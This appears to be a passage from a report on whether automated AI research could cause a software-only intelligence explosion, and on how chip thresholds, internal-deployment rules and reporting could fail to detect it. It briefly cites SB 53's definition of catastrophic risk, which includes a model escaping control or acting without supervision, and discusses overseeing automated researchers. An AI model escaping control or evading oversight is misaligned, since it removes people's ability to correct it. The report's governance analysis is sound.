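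However, the growth model also predicts that the effort needed for further progress will rise before an explosion. With an r of 1.39, researchers need about 65% more effort to keep up the same pace after each doubling of software quality. Under full automation, the same doubling supplies 100% more effort. The rising need for effort is a problem for the hypothesis only if it grows faster than AI can add research labour.

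The size of Naam's gap is also uncertain. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, closing the gap would take less than a doubling of the loop's strength. They think they probably overestimated its current strength, but the true value would have to be at most a third of their estimate to match Naam's range. Both calculations also describe the loop while people still do much of the research, not after full automation.

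In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, Naam (2026) questioned whether large groups of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he could be making the same mistake.

### Lambert's friction and Greenblatt's reply

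Nathan Lambert has helped train open language models, including Tülu 3. He expects "lossy self-improvement", his term for AI becoming central to its own development without causing an explosion. In his view, an explosion requires models that can keep producing better models, gains that get bigger each time, and no friction that builds up. He expects friction to undermine all three, and thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

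Much of Lambert's evidence comes from post-training. He estimates that more than 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. AI agents are good at improving one score, but the best researchers get many ideas to work together. His earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), gives an example from Tülu 3. His team added a small set of machine-written examples of following instructions, and the model also got better at mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that anyone could have reached it by steadily improving a score.

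Later results have weakened some of this evidence. In April 2025, Lambert saw no sign that language models would far outperform people in a narrow field, as AlphaGo had done in the board game Go. Language models have since made great progress in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues' agents also matched a developer's own post-training on six kinds of task at once, though only for a small model. Lambert's underlying reason is harder to dismiss. AlphaGo's training environment consisted entirely of Go, while AI research has no such clear boundary and no single way to check the result.

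Greenblatt agreed in the comments on that essay that AI research is messy and that automating the coding would not be enough. He expects progress to be about three times as fast once AI can do all the research engineering. He thinks people starting from that point, without AI and with a fixed stock of chips, would need roughly 3 to 10 years to build AI that could do the rest of the research. A steady threefold speed-up would shorten that to between 1 and 3.5 years.

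Once AI could do all of the research, it would do the messy parts too, faster and more cheaply than people, so messiness would delay an explosion but not limit it. But if people alone would need 30 years instead of 3 to 10, the wait would still be ten years with the same speed-up, and Lambert's forecast would be right for most practical purposes.

Greenblatt defends the shorter range by noting that AI went from AlexNet, an image classifier released in 2012, to GPT-4 in about ten years. He admits that growing compute drove much of that progress, which makes it weaker evidence for how fast AI would improve on a fixed stock of chips. He also thinks companies could train research judgement directly, by rewarding models for ideas that work in small experiments or for correctly predicting the results of training runs.

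### Davidson's middle position

Davidson takes a position between Lambert and the forecasters who expect superintelligence within months of full automation. He and Houlden describe their Forethought simulation as supporting an "intermediate view". Davidson argues that full automation would add so much research labour that progress would jump even if returns were poor, and that progress would then accelerate if returns were good. He has examined experiment compute and retraining separately, and expects each to slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent one.

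This makes his position hard to refute with a single objection. Even if r were slightly below 1, he would still expect several years of progress in the first year or so. But critics could also accept much of what he predicts and deny that it amounts to an "explosion".

### Why Patel changed his mind

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He says a major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, and he also cites figures from AI companies. Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day to more than $7,000.

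In a follow-up discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. His example is that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He argues that AI doesn't need to be good at everything to make rapid progress in AI research, and that this research would then improve everything else. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

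He bases this on how earlier advances spread. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked for writing and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods became useful in many other fields. If automated researchers found an algorithm while working on a narrow problem, it could spread in the same way.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that somebody first has to define what to improve, and that turning vague goals into scores a model can't cheat is most of the work. Patel replied with several measures that don't depend on any particular training method. Researchers could measure how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen, or test whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. These tests would be much harder to game than ordinary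 benchmarks, but they give slower and rarer feedback than a training run, so they would be less useful for guiding thousands of small experiments.

Wu also said that AI progress depends on data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, had tested this by comparing public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, which supports Wu's point. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and text generation, and AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields. If so, automated AI researchers could do both too. The study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show how much companies need outside experts for post-training.

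In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that getting better at AI research would not by itself make AI better at everything else. He says a system needs a source of problems to get good at solving them, and the real world supplies problems slowly. On this view, a company could automate all its research and still have to put its AI to work in hospitals, factories and offices before the AI became superhuman there. Reed and Patel could therefore both be right about AI research and disagree only about what comes after it.

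### What would change people's minds

The forum post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* lists observations that would make its author expect an explosion, and rates many of them as strong or weak evidence. This list and the arguments above suggest five questions on which the two sides make different predictions.

| Question | Proponents expect | Sceptics expect | Observation that would help decide |
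|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI do the messy parts of research? | Agents move from improving scores to leading research programmes | People still have to choose directions and combine results | Whether agents can improve a flagship model on many unseen tests at once |
| Does AI add labour faster than ideas get harder? | Software doubles at ever shorter intervals | Progress keeps its pace only with more chips and money | Whether progress still accelerates when chip supply stops keeping up |
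| How much compute does research need? | Results from small experiments carry over to large models | Important advances need near-frontier experiments | Whether groups with few chips keep making large contributions |
| How soon do the gains run out? | New parts of the training process to improve keep appearing | Major advances come further and further apart | Time between advances as big as the transformer, allowing for growth in labour |
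| Do gains in AI research spread? | A better learning algorithm helps in every field | Other fields wait for real-world experience | How quickly AI learns unfamiliar tasks that nobody trained it on |

Faster progress would not answer the question about labour while companies were still adding chips, because the extra experiments those chips allow could be the cause. The post's author would therefore treat continued acceleration after chip supplies neared their limits as strong evidence. A good randomised trial would also be strong evidence. A company that kept up with better-equipped competitors by having better researchers, as Anthropic has done, would be medium-strength evidence. Large gains from AI coding would be weak evidence, because the author expects research judgement to be the main constraint after full automation.

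The most informative groups to study on compute are those that can't easily buy more of it, such as universities with a few chips or Chinese companies under effective export restrictions. Their discoveries could be hard to interpret, though, because a leading company might have made them earlier and kept them secret.

Researchers have less hope of finding out in advance how soon the gains would run out. Current progress is weak evidence about ideas that nobody has tried. Neuroscientists might find that brains use a far more efficient learning algorithm, which would show room for improvement, but AI researchers would still have to work out how to copy it. Major advances are also hard to date, since few people recognised how important the transformer was when it first appeared.

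A commenter on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests studying the weaknesses that stop AI from doing real research tasks today, such as needing too much data, failing to generalise and being unable to keep learning during use. Rapid progress on these weaknesses would support Greenblatt's shorter timetable for automating the messy parts of research, while better benchmark scores without such progress would fit Lambert's view.

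Lambert proposed testing his forecast by how companies divide their compute between research and serving customers. If AI research could speed itself up, companies should put a larger share into research, so a falling share would support his forecast. Greenblatt accepts that companies' reluctance to spend all their compute on research is some evidence that returns are low. But he thinks they would change their minds after full automation, because even the savings on serving customers could pay for the AI researchers. OpenAI's growing internal use of coding agents doesn't settle Lambert's test, since it shows how the company divides its research compute, not how much compute it moves from customers to research.

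### Whether today's evidence can settle it

A commenter on the post about evidence argued that most of these observations would be of little use, because a software-only explosion probably depends on some mental ability that people can barely increase but AI could, such as working out good designs from very few experiments. If so, data on human researchers would be no more useful for predicting an explosion than data from the years before COVID-19 were for predicting how fast the virus would spread.

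The author replied that early automated researchers will probably work much like a very large human workforce, often with people managing them. If returns to such labour are too low, the loop will have trouble starting, whatever AI might do later. This is a good reason to take the historical estimates seriously for the start of an explosion, but a much weaker reason to trust them once AI researchers work in ways that people can't.

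If the commenter is right, sceptics could never fully win the argument by waiting. If a new generation of AI failed to set off an explosion, that would show only that it lacked a necessary ability, which the next generation might have. The commenter agreed that the probability of an explosion should fall with each failure, but slowly. By the time it was low, companies would have far more chips, and any explosion would no longer clearly be due to software alone.

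The post predicts reasonably decisive evidence on this dispute by 2030. Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, and Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. If they are right, that evidence may arrive only after an explosion has begun.

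## Why chip controls and outside observers could miss it

Governments that want to monitor or limit advanced AI have often started with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the data centre that houses them is hard to hide because it is large and draws a lot of power. A government can stop chips from reaching a buyer, whereas anyone who has an algorithm or a trained model can copy it. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a few firms dominate several key steps in making the chips.

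Export controls use these properties to limit how many advanced chips a country can buy. Compute thresholds use them to place extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of arithmetic operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two examples of thresholds, 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in an executive order by President Biden, which his successor revoked. Both kinds of rule treat computing power as a rough guide to what an AI system can do. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems would become far more capable on the same chips, so that guide would quickly go out of date.

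### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10^26 operations because models trained with that much compute have some dangerous ability. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at today's pace, so after 18 months a developer could produce the same ability with a sixteenth of the compute. If software improved ten times as fast, efficiency would double about every two weeks. After ten doublings, or 4.5 months, the developer would need only about a thousandth of the compute.

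The table also shows how many chips a three-month training run would take, assuming each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100.

| Time since the rule took effect | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 18 months at today's pace | 6 × 10^24 | 2,000 |
| 4.5 months at ten times today's pace | 10^23 | 30 |

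A regulator could lower the threshold, but would then have to watch many more organisations, some with only a few dozen chips. California's technology department will recommend changes to the state's threshold once a year, starting by January 2027. At today's pace, the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold between annual reviews. At ten times that pace, the same fall would take about five weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly warns that automated research could rapidly increase how much compute inspectors need to monitor.

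The figure of 30 chips is probably too low. Some of the largest past efficiency gains appeared only in large training runs, so they would shrink in a run a thousandth of the size. Other developers would also need to know the new algorithms, which a leading company might keep secret.

Even if the algorithms spread, the companies with the most compute would usually reach a new ability first. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), better software lets more developers afford a given level of performance and also gives every developer better performance for the same money. A fixed threshold would therefore still cover the most capable models as long as leading companies kept doing very large training runs.

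AI companies might stop doing training runs large enough to cross a rule's compute threshold, because faster software progress would favour shorter runs. If progress became ten times as fast, a company that had been using 5 × 10^26 operations per model might use 5 × 10^25 for a much better one. The company would then fall below the threshold without trying to avoid the rule.

Companies can also improve a model without another large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos on four ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute to run it. The paper found that none of the threshold rules it examined imposes any duty related to inference, although automated researchers need inference to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation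 to the list.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, deals with part of this problem by counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward a model's total compute. A company that keeps improving a covered model therefore remains covered. But if it trained a better model from scratch with less than 10^26 operations, that model would not be a "frontier model" under the law.

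Faster software progress could also weaken export controls. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to train an equally capable model in the same time. If the country can copy or rediscover the leader's methods, that gain takes about 15 months at today's pace of progress and six weeks at ten times that pace. If it can't, export controls could matter more, because the leader could use its extra chips to run more automated researchers and pull further ahead.

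### Why outsiders might not notice

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them. A released model leaves evidence of what it can do, because customers complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a system used only by its developer produces none of this evidence. It may also have fewer safeguards than the public version and be allowed to change the company's code or start training runs.

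The company would not need to buy more chips or build another data centre. It could switch existing chips from serving customers or doing other research to running automated researchers. Someone who tracked chip sales, construction or electricity use might see nothing unusual.

The workforce might use only a small share of the company's computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, an estimate they say could be about ten times too high or too low. If the central estimate is right and expert-level systems needed no more computing power than today's models, 1% of that capacity would be enough for 200,000 researchers.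 Their experiments would need additional chips.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold the most useful figures. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing their pretraining compute, and Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

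An explosion would be hard to keep completely secret, because thousands of people work at AI companies and some would talk. Customers might also notice sudden improvements in released models. But a company could take months to release a model, and in Chan and colleagues' worked example the later doublings of software quality take only a few weeks each.

### What current rules require

California, New York and the European Union all have rules that cover some internal use of AI. The table uses the text of SB 53 for California and Kwon and Casper's account for the other two. They published that account in January 2026, before New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

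| Rule | What large developers report about internal use | What officials may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The test data behind the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Confidential summaries every three months; critical safety incidents within 72 hours; a registration that developers renew every two years | Which internal systems a registered developer has, and the test data |
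| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of safety procedures; serious incidents | Detailed test results for models used only internally |

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers adopted California's definition of which models the law covers. The weaknesses of a fixed compute threshold therefore apply in both states.

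Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules:

- **Unclear scope.** Both state laws require developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. In Europe, Kwon and Casper think the AI Act covers most models that companies put to work internally, though nobody has tested its boundaries.
- **Assessments that go out of date.** A company can keep training an internal model and giving it new tools, and the company largely decides which changes are big enough to report.
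- **Lack of information.** Officials can't ask detailed questions about a system they don't know exists.

Faster progress would make the second gap much worse. Over three months at today's pace, software becomes about 1.6 times as efficient. At ten times that pace, it would become about 100 times as efficient, so a quarterly summary could describe systems that the company had already replaced several times.

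SB 53's requirements also concern harm rather than the speed of research. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by a model acting without human supervision, or a model escaping control. A company whose research had become ten times as fast would have to mention the speedup only if its own risk assessment connected it to such harm. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover a researcher who noticed that progress had sped up.

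New York's Department of Financial Services could clarify some of these points. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the department has broad authority to write and enforce rules under the RAISE Act.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let federal officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper note that the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying noncompliant models would never apply to one used only internally.

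### Figures that would reveal an explosion

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and what effect this has. It rates how easy each would be to collect and how reluctant companies would be to share it. These five bear most directly on a software-only explosion.

| Measure | Possible sign of an explosion | Other explanation or weakness | Commercial sensitivity |
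|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | It falls faster and faster | Growth in training compute may have caused part of the gain | Low to moderate |
| How the company divides its compute | More goes to running AI systems internally | Demand from customers may have changed | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | It rises | Chips may cost more, or training runs may be larger | Moderate |
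| How researchers spend their time | They do less research themselves and direct or check AI more | The company's priorities may have changed | Low to moderate |
| Use of AI in major decisions | AI helps decide which training runs to start | Staff may understate AI's role | High |

The first measure comes closest to testing the hypothesis, but its usefulness depends on how often companies report it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines it as a yearly change. In the worked example with an r of 1.39, software becomes about 13 times as efficient in the first year, versus about six times at a steady pace. Progress reaches ten times its original speed around month 17, before the next annual figure is due. Quarterly reports would show efficiency multiplying by about 1.6, 1.7, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.2 over the first five quarters. Regulators who received them could see the acceleration within the first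 year, if companies could measure efficiency that precisely.

Measures of automation might give less warning. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that AI could take over nearly all research tasks while one task still done by humans, such as choosing the direction of research, limited the pace of progress. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the share of work AI does.

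Companies would also collect most of these figures themselves and might understate them to avoid government intervention, though independent auditors could check them. To protect trade secrets, under the proposal, governments could collect some measures confidentially and combine them into industry totals. Regulators would still need each company's figures, because a sudden acceleration at one company might not show up in the totals.

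In September, Chan and colleagues recommended that governments consider making such reports compulsory. Stan notes that they wrote in a personal capacity, which matters because several of them work for companies that would have to report. They ask for three kinds of information:

- **Whether an explosion is likely:** estimates of the returns to research effort, evidence on bottlenecks, and how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.
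- **Whether one has begun:** the share of research contributions that come from AI, and the pace of improvements in algorithms.
- **Whether people are still in control:** how companies oversee AI researchers, where they use AI in major decisions, and any incidents involving internal systems.

They suggest applying the strictest requirements to companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed a set level of it. Such a rule would not go out of date just because training became cheaper, but someone would have to test unreleased systems.

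Companies can also report how automated their research is without deciding what should happen in response. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both published measures of research automation, but neither had proposed levels that would trigger limits. Anthropic's existing threshold applies to the overall pace of AI progress, not to these measures.

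### Where chip rules and inspectors would still help

The first software-only explosion would probably take place somewhere regulators already knew about. *The Closing Window* reports that the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A leading company would need such a centre for its training runs and experiments, even if its automated researchers used only a small part of it. Regulators would find it harder to learn what the chips were doing than to locate them. Once a capable model existed, though, someone could run copies of it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

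Chip controls would also be more effective if research needed a lot of compute. Barnett notes that limiting researchers' compute may slow software progress as well as training. If useful experiments have to be very large, a company with few chips would struggle to start an explosion. The compute objection is therefore an argument for chip controls, but the evidence for it is mixed, so it is uncertain how useful the controls would be.

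Kwon and Casper suggest a rule based on the total compute a company uses to run an internal system. Companies would find this harder to manipulate than a rule based on whether the system does important work, because judging that would depend largely on their own descriptions. But total compute might be a poor guide to risk. A harmless system could use a lot of compute, and more efficient software would let a company do more research below the limit.

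Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider having independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally, or placing auditors inside some companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor with access to internal records could check what chip counts don't show: whether a company had moved chips to automated research, whether its models needed less compute over time to reach the same score, and whether people still chose the experiments. METR saw some of this evidence at Anthropic, but only by invitation. Permanent auditors would need a legal right to the same records, the expertise to interpret them, and enough security to keep the records from competitors.
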